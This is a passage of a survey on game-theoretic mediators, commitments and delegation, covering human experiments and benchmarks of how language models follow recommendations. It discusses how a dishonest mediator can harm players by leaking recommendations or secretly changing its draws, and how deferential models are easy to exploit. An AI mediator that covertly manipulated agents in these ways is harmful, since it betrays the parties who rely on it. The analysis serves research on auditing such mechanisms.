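Welfare is highest, at 3, if the first driver swerves and the second goes. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if that happens. If the second driver goes, swerving would then leave the first driver with −19, which is worse than crashing, so going becomes the first driver's dominant action. The second driver's best response is to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, and welfare falls to 2.

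Geffner and colleagues prevent this by letting players add to their promises only in small steps, with a vote after each step. If anyone votes to stop, the players play the game with the promises made so far. Suppose two players get 0 each if both choose A, 10 and −3 if both choose B, and −2 each if their choices differ. The first player can raise its promised payment for B by 1 in each of six steps, until both choosing B gives the first player 4 and the second 3. If either player departs from the plan, both choose A and get nothing. No single step is large enough to make that threat fail, so neither gains by departing.

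Except in a few degenerate cases, this protocol, with a suitable limit on each step, can achieve any payoffs that maximise welfare and make every player strictly better off than in some Nash equilibrium of the original game. It does not ensure that players will find the plan or agree on how to divide the gains.

### Letting a mediator make the move

Monderer and Tennenholtz proposed a different kind of mediator in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009), which plays for any players who choose to delegate their moves to it. The mediator announces in advance what it will do for each possible set of delegators.

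In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. This gives each player a third option:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it yields 3 instead of 1 if the other player delegates. Both players delegating is therefore an equilibrium, and it raises welfare from 2 to 6.

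The delegation mediator succeeds because it stops cooperating when one player stays out, so a player who refuses to delegate gets only 1. Commitment alone would not be enough. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players also have to commit before they hear their recommendations, but if one refuses, the other still plays as the mediator recommends. If the mediator recommends cooperation to both, a player who refuses and defects gets 5 instead of 3. More generally, a player who refuses and always defects gains at least 1 every time the mediator would have told that player to cooperate, so mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

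Delegation also raises the maximum welfare in chicken. If both drivers delegate, the mediator can make both swerve, for a welfare of 12 instead of the 10.5 possible with recommendations. If only one delegates, the mediator can swerve for that driver with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium. The other driver then expects 4.67 instead of the 6 from delegating, so both delegate.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in every symmetric game, some mediator of this kind achieves the highest possible welfare in an equilibrium where everyone delegates. They mainly studied a stronger requirement, that groups of players cannot gain by staying out together either.

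### Learning when to cooperate

In larger games, the right rule for each set of delegators may be unknown in advance. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train the mediator by trial and error alongside the agents. Their "naive" mediator maximises the total reward of the agents that have delegated.

That is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Without a mediator, the agents learned to defect almost always. With one, each agent delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate 98% of the time if both agents delegated and about 1% of the time if only one did.

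The naive mediator fails when an agent can profit from others' cooperation without cooperating. Suppose three agents each decide whether to contribute one unit to a common pool, which doubles the contributions and divides the result equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two do, each gains 1/3 and the third agent gains 4/3. The naive mediator contributes whenever at least two agents have delegated, so the third agent is better off staying out.

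The mediator can fix this problem by cooperating less when an agent doesn't delegate. If only two agents delegate, the mediator should contribute for them with probability 3/4. The third agent then expects 3/4 × 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as from joining. Ivanov and colleagues train a "constrained" mediator to find such rules. It still maximises total reward, but two conditions must hold on average: agents that delegate must do at least as well as they would by staying out, and agents that stay out must do no better than they would by delegating. Whenever the mediator violates a condition, the training procedure gives that condition more weight.

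In the game with three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute for two delegators with a probability of 0.77, close to the ideal 0.75. On a scale where 1 is the highest possible reward, the average results were:

| | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 agents** | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **10 agents** | 0 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| **25 agents** | 0 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

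A mediator can also fail by asking too much of one agent. In another of their games, mutual defection pays each agent 1 and mutual cooperation pays each 2, but the second agent can also sacrifice itself, which gives the first 5 and the second nothing. The naive mediator chose the sacrifice because it has the highest total, so the second agent stopped delegating and both defected. The constrained mediator mixed cooperation and sacrifice in a ratio of about 60 to 40. The second agent then expected slightly more than it would get from mutual defection, both agents delegated, and welfare was 4.35, compared with the 4.5 that is the most any mediator could achieve.

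Longer commitments make the mediator's task easier. In a ten-round version of the contribution game with three agents, the constrained mediator scored 0.48 when agents could leave after every round and 0.99 when they had to delegate for all ten. With the long commitment, even the naive mediator scored 0.96. The researchers used only games simple enough that they knew the best outcome beforehand, and left more complex games to later work.

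### Language models that design their own mediators

*CoopEval* tests whether language models can use such mediators. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. The models faced four dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing.
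- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other.
- **Public goods:** three players each contribute to a common pool or keep their money. The pool multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally.
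- **Trust:** one player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides whether to share the returns.

For mediation, each model proposed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would play for each possible number of delegators. The models then voted for all the proposals they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes took effect, with ties broken at random. Finally, each model chose an action or delegated to the mediator. The procedure for contracts was similar. A contract specified a payment to or from the other players for each action, and took effect only if everyone signed. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract that makes each defector pay the other player 2 makes cooperation the dominant action.

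The researchers also let models play repeatedly with the same partner, or with changing partners whose past behaviour they could see. They tried every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps of selection in which models that earned more became more common.

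| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' earlier partners shown** | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Reputation, with only partners' own history shown** | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, and selection eliminated the remaining cooperation. Selection increased cooperation when mediation or contracts were available, because the models that used the mechanism well earned more. When models explained their choices, they most often cited their own payoff, so the cooperation did not depend on goodwill.

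Contracts did better than mediation mainly because of the public goods game, where contracts scored 0.88 and mediation 0.47. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores were almost equal. Much of mediation's shortfall came from the weaker models. Under mediation, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

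Some of the proposed mediators would not have worked. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator that cooperates even for a lone delegator lets the other player refuse to delegate, defect and get 3 instead of 2. In that game and in the trust game, between 80% and 89% of the proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Voting made these mistakes less harmful, since the players needed only one sound proposal.

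In the stag hunt, included as a comparison, cooperation is already an equilibrium, so a recommendation could in principle be enough. The average payoff rose from 3.67 without a mechanism to 4.71 with mediation and 4.33 with contracts, out of a possible 5. Contracts did not solve the coordination problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, and may be too complicated for weaker models.

These results come from small games with known payoffs, in which the mediator always did what it had announced. Even then, neither mediation nor contracts guarantee cooperation, because everyone defecting is still an equilibrium in all four dilemmas. A player who expects the others to defect gains nothing by delegating alone, and a contract that only one player signs has no effect. The simulated selection started from a population in which most models already delegated or signed, so it does not show that a population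 of defectors would begin to cooperate.

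## Whether people and language models follow recommendations

Obedience constraints assume that everyone else obeys, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that players will follow a mediator's recommendations. Compliance also depends on whether players trust the mediator and one another.

Proposals for mediators often neglect this need for trust. *Noncooperative Virtual Queue Coordination via Uncertainty-Aware Correlated Equilibria* (2026), which is about airlines that share a virtual queue, treats compliance as voluntary but assumes that "rational agents find it optimal to comply". This is true for airlines that expect the others to comply. Economists have tested whether people follow recommendations, mostly with games like chicken.

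### Recommendations in the laboratory

Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, used a version of chicken in which each player gets 39 if both swerve and 3 if neither does. If only one swerves, that player gets 9 and the other gets 48. A quarter of the time, the mediator told both players to swerve. Otherwise, it told one player, chosen at random, to go straight and the other to swerve. This is the best correlated equilibrium of the game, and it gives each player 31.1 on average, compared with 28.5 for a public coin toss between the two pure equilibria.

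In Duffy and Feltovich's *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (2010), people followed roughly 80% of the recommendations. They earned more than in the mixed equilibrium but less than they would have if everyone had always obeyed. When Cason and Sharma paired people with a computer program that always obeyed, people played the correlated equilibrium. They also did so when another person received the program's earnings, so concern about someone else's payoff does not explain the earlier disobedience. Cason and Sharma conclude that people had disobeyed because they were unsure what the other players would do.

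In this game, a player told to swerve has a reason to disobey if they expect even a little disobedience from the other player. There is a 0.6 probability that the other was told to go, so swerving and going are both worth 21 if the other obeys. If the other disobeys one time in five, swerving is worth 22.2 and going is worth 22.8.

Duffy and Feltovich tested whether people follow any recommendation or only those that form a good equilibrium. Their 192 subjects, mostly students, played chicken for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with recommendations in 20 of the rounds. Each player got 7 if both swerved and 0 if both went, while a player who went alone got 9 and the other got 3. The instructions gave the probabilities and made clear that nobody had to obey. Each group received one of four kinds of recommendation:

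- **Good:** both swerve, only the first swerves or only the second swerves, with probability 1/3 each.
- **Coin toss:** one player goes and the other swerves, with equal probability.
- **Bad:** one player goes and the other swerves 80% of the time, and both go 20% of the time.
- **Very good:** both swerve 80% of the time, and one player goes 20% of the time. This is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "swerve" gains by going.

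The "chance" column shows how often players would have matched their recommendations if they had ignored them and randomised as in the mixed equilibrium.

| Recommendations | Followed | Chance | Average payoff | Payoff if all obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | – | 5.39 | – |
| **Good** | 73% | 53% | 5.44 | 6.33 |
| **Coin toss** | 67% | 50% | 5.65 | 6.00 |
| **Bad** | 54% | 48% | 5.18 | 4.80 |
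| **Very good** | 60% | 58% | 5.35 | 6.80 |

The very good recommendations offered the highest payoffs, but people learned to ignore them. They followed recommendations to "swerve" about 75% of the time in the early rounds but just over 50% of the time in the last ones, so they were not simply trying to please the experimenters.

The bad recommendations satisfied every obedience constraint, yet people followed them only slightly more often than chance. Once many players ignore such a mediator, the others have less reason to follow its recommendations. On average, players who followed a bad recommendation to "go" earned no more than those who didn't.

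The good recommendations changed how people played but had almost no effect on what they earned. Differences in average payoff between the four kinds of recommendation were not statistically significant. This may be because players didn't obey often enough. If each player independently follows a good recommendation 73% of the time, the average payoff is 5.38, practically the same as the 5.40 of the mixed equilibrium. The mediator improves on that equilibrium only if obedience exceeds about 74%. Each player still did better by obeying. For a player who heard "go", this requires only a 60% chance that the other player swerves.

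### Why people disobeyed

Duffy and Feltovich found that people were more likely to follow a recommendation if doing so had worked well for them in earlier rounds, but this explained little of the variation in their choices.

Unequal payoffs had a much larger effect. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, had 288 people play games in which two players must choose different actions to earn anything. The player who chooses A then earns more than the player who chooses B. A computer randomly recommended A to one player and B to the other. The last column of the table shows how likely the other player must be to obey for a recommendation to choose B to be worth following, in money terms.

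| Payoffs for A and B | Followed "A" | Followed "B" | Confidence needed for "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 and 7** | 92% | 84% | 59% |
| **13 and 7** | 87% | 79% | 65% |
| **10 and 4** | 94% | 67% | 71% |
| **7 and 1** | 91% | 58% | 88% |
| **10 and 1** | 87% | 47% | 91% |
| **13 and 1** | 92% | 41% | 93% |

Nearly everyone followed the recommendation when it favoured them. When the payoffs were 13 and 1, most people rejected a recommendation that would give them the 1, although this usually left both players with nothing. Anbarcı and colleagues' explanation is that some people dislike inequality so much that they would rather both players get nothing than get 1 while the other gets 13.

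Doubt about whether the other player will obey could also produce this pattern, because players obey "B" less often as the confidence needed to do so rises. In the last two games, players told "A" obeyed slightly less often than that level of confidence required, so players told "B" earned slightly more on average by choosing A. The distinction matters for AI agents because an agent that cares only about its owner's payoff would not reject a recommendation out of envy, but it could reject one because it isn't confident enough that its partner will obey.

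In a later part of the experiment, one player in each pair decided whether both received recommendations. The players asked for them 78% of the time and then followed them more often than before, although by then they also had more practice.

Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, list other influences researchers have found, including how direct the recommendations are and whether they are private or public. They also reversed the usual roles by having subjects act as the mediator and choose probabilities for recommendations to perfectly rational robot players. Subjects earned money only if the robots would follow every recommendation, and more if the worse-off robot did better.

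With five attempts per game, 79% of participants found the best plan in a game like the concert example. In two versions of chicken, only 18% and 30% found it, although more than 90% found some plan that the robots would obey. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% realised that they had to recommend mutual defection, and many kept recommending cooperation. In chicken, participants made the opposite mistake and told both players to swerve less often than they could have. Even when obedience is not in doubt, an operator should solve the linear program rather than rely on intuition.

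### How language models coordinate on their own

A mediator is useful only where agents would otherwise do badly. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do without one, using *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of 1,535 stories about risky decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story has the structure of a simple two-player game. When each of 15 models played against itself, they reached the outcome with the highest welfare in 61% of cases. The rate was 77% in chicken and 47% in both the prisoner's dilemma and a game like the concert example. Pairing different models lowered the average by about six percentage points.

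The models' choices depended heavily on how the games were presented. When the prisoner's dilemma was presented as payoffs alone, without a story, models defected against each other in 91% of games on average. In games where the players only had to match, the models succeeded partly by picking whichever option was listed first, and shuffling the options reduced their success by 10.5 points.

Models are worse at choosing different actions from each other than at choosing the same one. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played one-shot games without communication, knowing that their partner was a copy of the same model. The scoring scale runs from −1 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

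Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. But several open-weight models scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for choosing different actions. Two copies that reason in the same way tend to make the same choice, and they have no way to decide which one should choose differently. A mediator would give them one by privately recommending an action to each.

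Different models also share fewer of the tendencies that help copies of the same model give matching answers. *Can LLMs Coordinate?* tested whether five reasoning models could give the same answers to 75 short prompts. They did well on concrete prompts, such as naming a European capital, where they could all answer Paris. They did worse on open-ended prompts, and the best model, GPT-5, averaged only 1.84 matches per prompt.

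#### A model of noisy choices

Zhao and colleagues use correlated equilibrium to describe such play rather than to improve it. Their *correlated quantal response equilibrium* loosens the obedience constraints by a separate tolerance for each action. It then selects the most evenly spread distribution that meets the loosened constraints, which gives a single prediction. They compared it with *logit quantal response equilibrium*, a standard model in which players choose independently of one another and choose better actions more often.

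In 12 games that people had played in earlier experiments, the new model's prediction error was 57% lower than the standard model's. Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions by six versions of GPT-5 in the same games. For pairs of AI players, the new model's error was only 3% lower, and both models fitted AI play much worse than human play. When they combined human and AI choices that had been made separately, the standard model did better than the new one.

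Zhao and colleagues scored both models on the same data they used to fit them. This somewhat favours the new model, which has four adjustable tolerances in a game where each player has two actions, while the standard model has one adjustable number. The players received no recommendations, so the fitted tolerances do not show how far a player would stray from a mediator's advice.

### Advice to language models

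Cobben and colleagues also added short texts to their stories to see what would improve the outcomes. With six models, a text about a trusted mediator helped the most, ahead of texts about messages, contracts, penalties or payments. It raised the share of outcomes with the highest welfare from 62% to about 93%.

The paper describes correlated recommendations drawn from a known random device, but its experiment did not test correlated equilibrium. The models read that a respected mediator had privately recommended a particular action. They were not given any probabilities or told that the other player was also getting advice. The recommended action was always the model's part of a fair outcome with high joint payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that action was cooperation, which no correlated equilibrium can recommend.

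About a third of the stories are prisoner's dilemmas, so to average 93%, the models must have cooperated in most of them, following advice that a self-interested player would reject. People in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment stopped following advice of this kind, but they played for money and had 20 rounds to learn. The models made a single choice after reading a story that described the mediator as wise or fair. Their deference raised welfare here, but it would also make them easy to exploit.

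Other results from the same experiment suggest that models do reason about their partners. In chicken, the share of crashes rose from 6% to 26% when each player was told that the other had promised to swerve, and to 38% when each was told that the other was under contract to swerve. Many players given this information decided to go. A mediator avoids this problem by telling each player only its own recommended action.

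In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues at IBM trained a mediator for repeated games between language models. It learns when to intervene by trial and error, with only the players' welfare as feedback. One version accounts for an intervention's effect on later rounds, while a simpler version accounts only for the current round.

The first version achieved higher welfare than never or always intervening, and about as much as middling hand-written mediators. Without being programmed to be selective, it learned to intervene in games where the models failed to coordinate and to stay passive where they coordinated on their own. Removing the content of its messages lowered welfare, but made no difference for a mediator that always intervened. The simpler version did worse in social dilemmas but matched hand-written rules in a game where firms compete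 on price.

The learned mediator did better than the best hand-written rule with the prompt that suited it best. It did not keep this advantage with other prompts, and it worked poorly when the players' prompts differed from those in its training. An operator who doesn't control how other people set up their agents could not rely on it. The mediator also does not have to satisfy obedience constraints, so its success depends on how particular models react to its messages.

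Training can determine whether an agent follows a mediator's recommendations. Sampat (2026), in *Learning Correlated Equilibrium Via Neural Network Regret Minimisation*, trained small neural networks, not language models, to play games with a mediator. Networks trained to minimise ordinary regret learned to ignore the mediator and play a Nash equilibrium, while those trained to minimise swap regret, which measures the gain from disobeying each recommendation, learned to follow the mediator, even in new coordination games.

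Other experiments with language models change the game in ways other than adding private recommendations. In *CoopEval*, the mediator makes the move for players who delegate to it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives each model a score for how similar its partner is to it, which can lead it to cooperate, but does not recommend an action. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), agents read one another's proposed moves, including some from corrupted agents, but these proposals are public.

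### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have given current language models private recommendations drawn from a computed correlated equilibrium. Such a test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could use the game of chicken with payoffs of 6, 7, 2 and 0, give the actions neutral names, and tell both models the payoffs and the mediator's probabilities. They would then compare five conditions:

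1. **No mediator**, to find out how well the models do alone.
2. **The best correlated equilibrium**, with a welfare of 10.5, in which a player who hears "swerve" is indifferent.
3. **Aumann's distribution**, with a welfare of 10, in which obeying "swerve" is better by 0.5.
4. **The worst correlated equilibrium**, with a welfare of 7.2.
5. **"Swerve" for both players every time**, which would give a welfare of 12 but is not an equilibrium.

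A model that follows recommendations in all four conditions with a mediator is deferring to the mediator, as the models in *GT-HARMBENCH* seem to have done. A model that follows them in the second, third and fourth conditions but not in the fifth is behaving as the theory assumes. If it follows them only in the second and third, it resembles the people in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment. If models follow recommendations more often in the third condition than in the second, that would suggest that an operator should give up some welfare for a safety margin.

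Each model should play against a copy of itself, a different model and a program that always follows the mediator's recommendations, and should be told which one it is facing. If it follows recommendations much more often with the program, its disobedience elsewhere comes from doubt that the other player will follow them, as with Cason and Sharma's subjects. If it disobeys even with the program, it may have misinterpreted the probabilities or may be treating the mediator as unreliable. Asking it beforehand how likely the other player is to obey would help separate these explanations.

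The researchers should measure welfare as well as obedience. Under the best correlated equilibrium, if each player independently obeys with probability *q*, welfare is 4.5 + 6*q*. This exceeds the mixed equilibrium's 9.33 only if *q* is above about 81%, so the 73% that Duffy and Feltovich observed with good recommendations would not be enough here. With a thousand recommendations of each kind, the researchers could measure an obedience rate of about 80% to within 2.5 percentage points. Since models react so strongly to wording, they would also have to vary the prompts, the names of the actions and the payoffs, or they might only learn how a model responds to one description of a famous game.

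## When the mediator serves someone else's interests

The obedience constraints ensure that each player has reason to follow the mediator's recommendations, even if the mediator works against the players' interests.

### Harmful plans that both drivers obey

In the game of chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both go, while a driver who goes alone gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the operator cares only about the first driver. The mediator then always tells the first driver to go and the second to swerve. This is one of the game's pure Nash equilibria, so both obey. The second driver gets 2, compared with 5.25 in the best correlated equilibrium, and their combined payoff is 9 instead of 10.5.

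A hostile mediator can hurt both drivers. Suppose it recommends each of the two outcomes in which only one driver goes with probability 0.4, and recommends that both go with probability 0.2. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other has heard "go", so obeying is worth 2 and going is worth 0. If a driver hears "go", the other has heard "swerve" with probability 2/3. Obeying is then worth 2/3 × 7 = 14/3, and swerving is worth (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2), which is also 14/3. Both drivers obey, although they crash a fifth of the time. Each gets 3.6 on average, so welfare is 7.2, lower than in any Nash equilibrium of the game.

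No correlated equilibrium has lower expected welfare than this one. A driver told to go obeys only if the other is at least twice as likely to swerve as to go. Each outcome in which only one driver goes must therefore be at least twice as likely as a crash, so crashes can happen at most one time in five. Welfare is at least 9 when the drivers don't crash, so expected welfare is at least 0.8 × 9 = 7.2.

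Either driver can ignore the mediator, but that offers little protection. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) describes an agent as choosing between following a partly misaligned mediator and refusing its advice. The obedience constraints already cover this choice. Under the hostile plan, a driver who ignores the mediator and always swerves gets (0.4 × 6) + (0.6 × 2) = 3.6, the same as by obeying. Under the plan that favours the first driver, the second gets at most 2 either way. Being able to refuse guarantees a player only what they can secure whatever the others do, which in chicken is 2.

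Refusing is even less attractive if the mediator can respond. If one driver opts out of the hostile plan and always swerves, the mediator could tell the other to go every time, which would reduce the first driver's payoff from 3.6 to 2. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) studies a related threat, in which a third party uses information from the other participants to punish someone who refuses to take part. The threat may fail if nothing binds the third party to carry it out.

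The drivers could raise their welfare to at least 9 by both ignoring the hostile plan and playing any Nash equilibrium. But each would have to expect the other to ignore the plan too, and they would still have to settle on an equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich found that people were reluctant to follow bad recommendations, which had the same probabilities as this plan. Language models that defer to a mediator, as those in *GT-HARMBENCH* seemed to do, might not be as reluctant.

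### The price of mediation

*The Price of Mediation* (Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues, 2014) measures how much harm a mediator can do. The *price of mediation* is the welfare of the worst correlated equilibrium divided by the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium. In chicken it is 7.2/9 = 0.8. It cannot exceed 1, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and lower values mean more harm. The measure covers incompetence as well as malice, which matters because many real mediators use rules of thumb that nobody has shown to be optimal.

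With two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, the price of mediation is always above 2/3 but can come arbitrarily close to it. Another version of chicken illustrates this. Each driver gets 0.99 if both swerve and 0 if both go, while a driver who goes alone gets 1 and the other gets 0.01. Every Nash equilibrium has a welfare of at least 1. A mediator can lower welfare to 0.67 by putting probability 1/3 on a crash and 1/3 on each outcome in which only one driver goes.

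When the numbers in a game represent costs, the price of mediation is the highest total cost in a correlated equilibrium divided by the highest in a Nash equilibrium. For two players with two actions each, it is always below 2. In a game that comes close to this limit, the worst Nash equilibrium costs the players 1 in total. A mediator can raise the average total to about 1.96 by recommending, about once in 10,000 draws, an outcome that costs the first player 10,000. The first player could avoid this risk by taking its other action, but that would cost it 0.98 almost every time. The risk costs the same on average, so the player has no reason to disobey.

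In larger games, the harm a mediator can do has no limit. Bradonjić and colleagues give an example with two players and three actions each. With one choice of payoffs, the only Nash equilibrium has a welfare of 1,010, while a correlated equilibrium has a welfare of about 19. In the correlated equilibrium, the mediator recommends the good outcome about once in a thousand draws and otherwise recommends outcomes with much lower payoffs.

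The results for load balancing games are closer to practical uses. Each player sends a job to one of several machines, and the player's cost depends on how many jobs that machine receives. If costs rise linearly with the number of jobs, no correlated equilibrium is worse than the worst Nash equilibrium. If each extra job adds less cost than the one before, the price of mediation is at most 4. But if each extra job adds more, as when a machine becomes overloaded, the price of mediation can grow exponentially with the number of players.

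### Games in which a mediator can do only limited harm

In some games, a mediator cannot push welfare below half of the highest possible level. *The power of mediators* (Fujii, 2025) studies one such class, called *valid utility games*. In these games, an agent's contribution never lowers welfare, but it adds less when the other agents already contribute more. Each agent earns at least what its choice adds to welfare, and the agents' payoffs add up to no more than welfare. Examples include devices that choose base stations and volunteers who choose tasks.

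The bound of one half comes from comparing an equilibrium with the best joint plan:

1. Each agent could ignore the mediator and do its part in the best plan. Its equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as its payoff from doing so.
2. That payoff is at least what the agent's part would add to welfare.
3. Because of diminishing returns, these additions together are at least as large as the gap between the best welfare and the equilibrium welfare.
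4. Equilibrium welfare is at least the sum of the agents' payoffs, so it is at least as large as the gap. It must therefore be at least half of the best welfare.

The option to ignore the mediator is enough to establish this bound, though it gives drivers little protection in chicken. The bound holds because an agent that ignores the mediator earns at least what it contributes.

A mediator can still cause large losses within the limit. Suppose two agents can do jobs worth 1 each, and each earns what it adds to the total. The first can do job A or job B, while the second can only do job A or stay idle. The mediator sends the first agent to job A and tells the second to stay idle. The first would earn no more at job B, and the second would add nothing by also doing job A, so both obey. Together they produce 1, but they could produce 2 if the first did job B and the second did job A.

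Adrian Vetta proved the bound for Nash equilibria in 2002, and Tim Roughgarden later extended it to coarse correlated equilibria. Fujii considers agents with private information and compares their welfare with the welfare that someone who knew all of that information could achieve. The results for the best equilibria apply to *basic utility games*, which are valid utility games where each agent earns exactly what it adds to welfare. The table shows the share of the highest possible welfare that these equilibria guarantee when the agents' private information is statistically independent.

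| What the mediator knows | Worst equilibrium, valid utility games | Best equilibrium, basic utility games |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing private** | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| **What agents report, truthfully or not** | 0.5 | At most 0.8 |
| **All private information** | Between 0.32 and 0.44 | 1 |

A mediator that knows everything can achieve the best outcome in every basic utility game, but in some valid utility games it can do more harm than a less informed one. In one of Fujii's examples, half of the agents are ordinary and can each serve only one randomly assigned site. The other half can serve any site and have priority, so they take a site's whole payoff even if an ordinary agent is there. The mediator sends each priority agent to a site that an ordinary agent serves. The priority agent loses nothing by obeying, because it doesn't know which sites are empty and would expect to earn the same elsewhere.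 With 1,000 sites and 500 agents of each kind, the agents serve about 394 sites instead of the 894 they could have served.

This plan would fail if the mediator had to ask the ordinary agents where they were, because one could name a false site to send its rival elsewhere. But the freedom to lie can also prevent a good outcome. In the example behind the figure of 0.8, one agent wants another to stay away from its job, so it would report whatever achieved this. The mediator therefore cannot use that agent's reports and has to give the other agent the same advice every time.

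The guarantees are much weaker if the agents' private information is correlated. With *n* agents, the ratio of welfare in the worst equilibrium to the highest welfare may then shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The mediator's malice is only part of the reason, because agents who know little about one another may do this badly without any mediator.

### Whose payoff counts

An operator can openly favour one party by setting the mediator's objective. Zhang and Sandholm's method for finding the best communication equilibrium takes the mediator's payoff function as an input, so whoever chooses that function determines which equilibrium the players get.

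Small changes in the objective can have large effects. Suppose the mediator's operator in chicken maximises a weighted sum of the drivers' payoffs. The best plan gives each driver 5.25 as long as the first driver's weight is between 1 and about 1.86 times the second's. Above 1.86, the best plan is always to tell the first driver to go, and the second driver's payoff drops to 2.

Publishing the objective helps outsiders audit the mediator. If the operator also publishes the payoffs it used, anyone can solve the linear program again and check whether the plan is optimal. They would still need to know whether the payoffs are accurate, because an operator can also favour a player by misstating what the players want.

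But publishing the probabilities doesn't give the disadvantaged player a better option. The second driver can see from them that the mediator always favours the first, but still does best by swerving. The information is more useful before the agents adopt a mediator, when their owners can compare the mediators' objectives and reject an unfair one.

### Leaks and secret changes to the draw

A mediator can publish a fair plan, follow it exactly and still favour one player by leaking information. Suppose it uses the best correlated equilibrium in chicken but secretly tells the first driver what it has recommended to the second. Whenever both are told to swerve, the first driver goes instead. This raises the first driver's average payoff from 5.25 to 5.75 and lowers the second driver's from the same starting point to 3.25. An auditor who checked the draws would find nothing wrong. The second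 driver might notice that the first never swerves when both should, but could not tell whether the cause was a leak or ordinary disobedience.

The operator can also change the draw itself. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies when a sender would secretly depart from its announced policy for sending messages. It assumes that recipients can observe how often each message occurs but not how the sender chooses it. A policy is *credible* if the sender cannot gain by changing it while keeping these frequencies the same.

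In Lin and Liu's example, a dealer has 30 good used cars and 70 bad ones, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer earns 2 from each sale, regardless of quality, and 1 from keeping a good car. The dealer announces that all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones will pass inspection, so a car that passes is 50% likely to be good and buyers will buy it. But the dealer could secretly fail the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. Buyers would still see 60 cars pass, and the dealer would earn 150 instead of 120. Buyers who anticipate this will not trust the inspection, and Lin and Liu show that the dealer then cannot sell any cars.

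The same policy is credible for a school that grades its students, if 30% of them are strong and employers hire only those who are at least 50% likely to be strong. The school earns 2 from placing a strong student and 1 from placing a weak one, so swapping strong students for weak ones would reduce its earnings. Whether a policy is credible depends on what the sender would gain from such swaps.

Lin and Liu's model has a single recipient or public messages, so it applies to private recommendations only by analogy. The best plan for chicken tells each driver to swerve three quarters of the time. A dishonest mediator could instead tell both drivers to swerve three quarters of the time and both to go the other quarter. Each driver would hear each recommendation as often as before, but they would crash a quarter of the time, and welfare would fall from 10.5 to 9.

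Any change that keeps the frequencies the same makes crashes more likely and lowers both drivers' payoffs equally, so an operator who wants either driver to do well has no reason to make this change. But an operator who also owns a repair shop might profit from the extra crashes.

In this case, the first crash would reveal that something was wrong, because the published plan never leads to one. Where agents can't see one another's actions, the operator could record every draw and let an auditor inspect the records after play. With 400 draws, an auditor could estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often the mediator told both drivers to swerve. This would expose large changes to a frequently used plan, but not a disaster recommended once in 10,000 draws or a single dishonest draw in an important negotiation. The auditor must also be trustworthy, unless the agents use a cryptographic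 protocol to make the draw themselves.

### Corrupted messages

Even an honest mediator may have to send its recommendations through other companies' software. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (2022), a signal passes through a line of intermediaries, each with its own interests. An intermediary passes the signal on unchanged only if it can't gain by making the signal less informative, so the sender can rely only on signals that no intermediary wants to distort.

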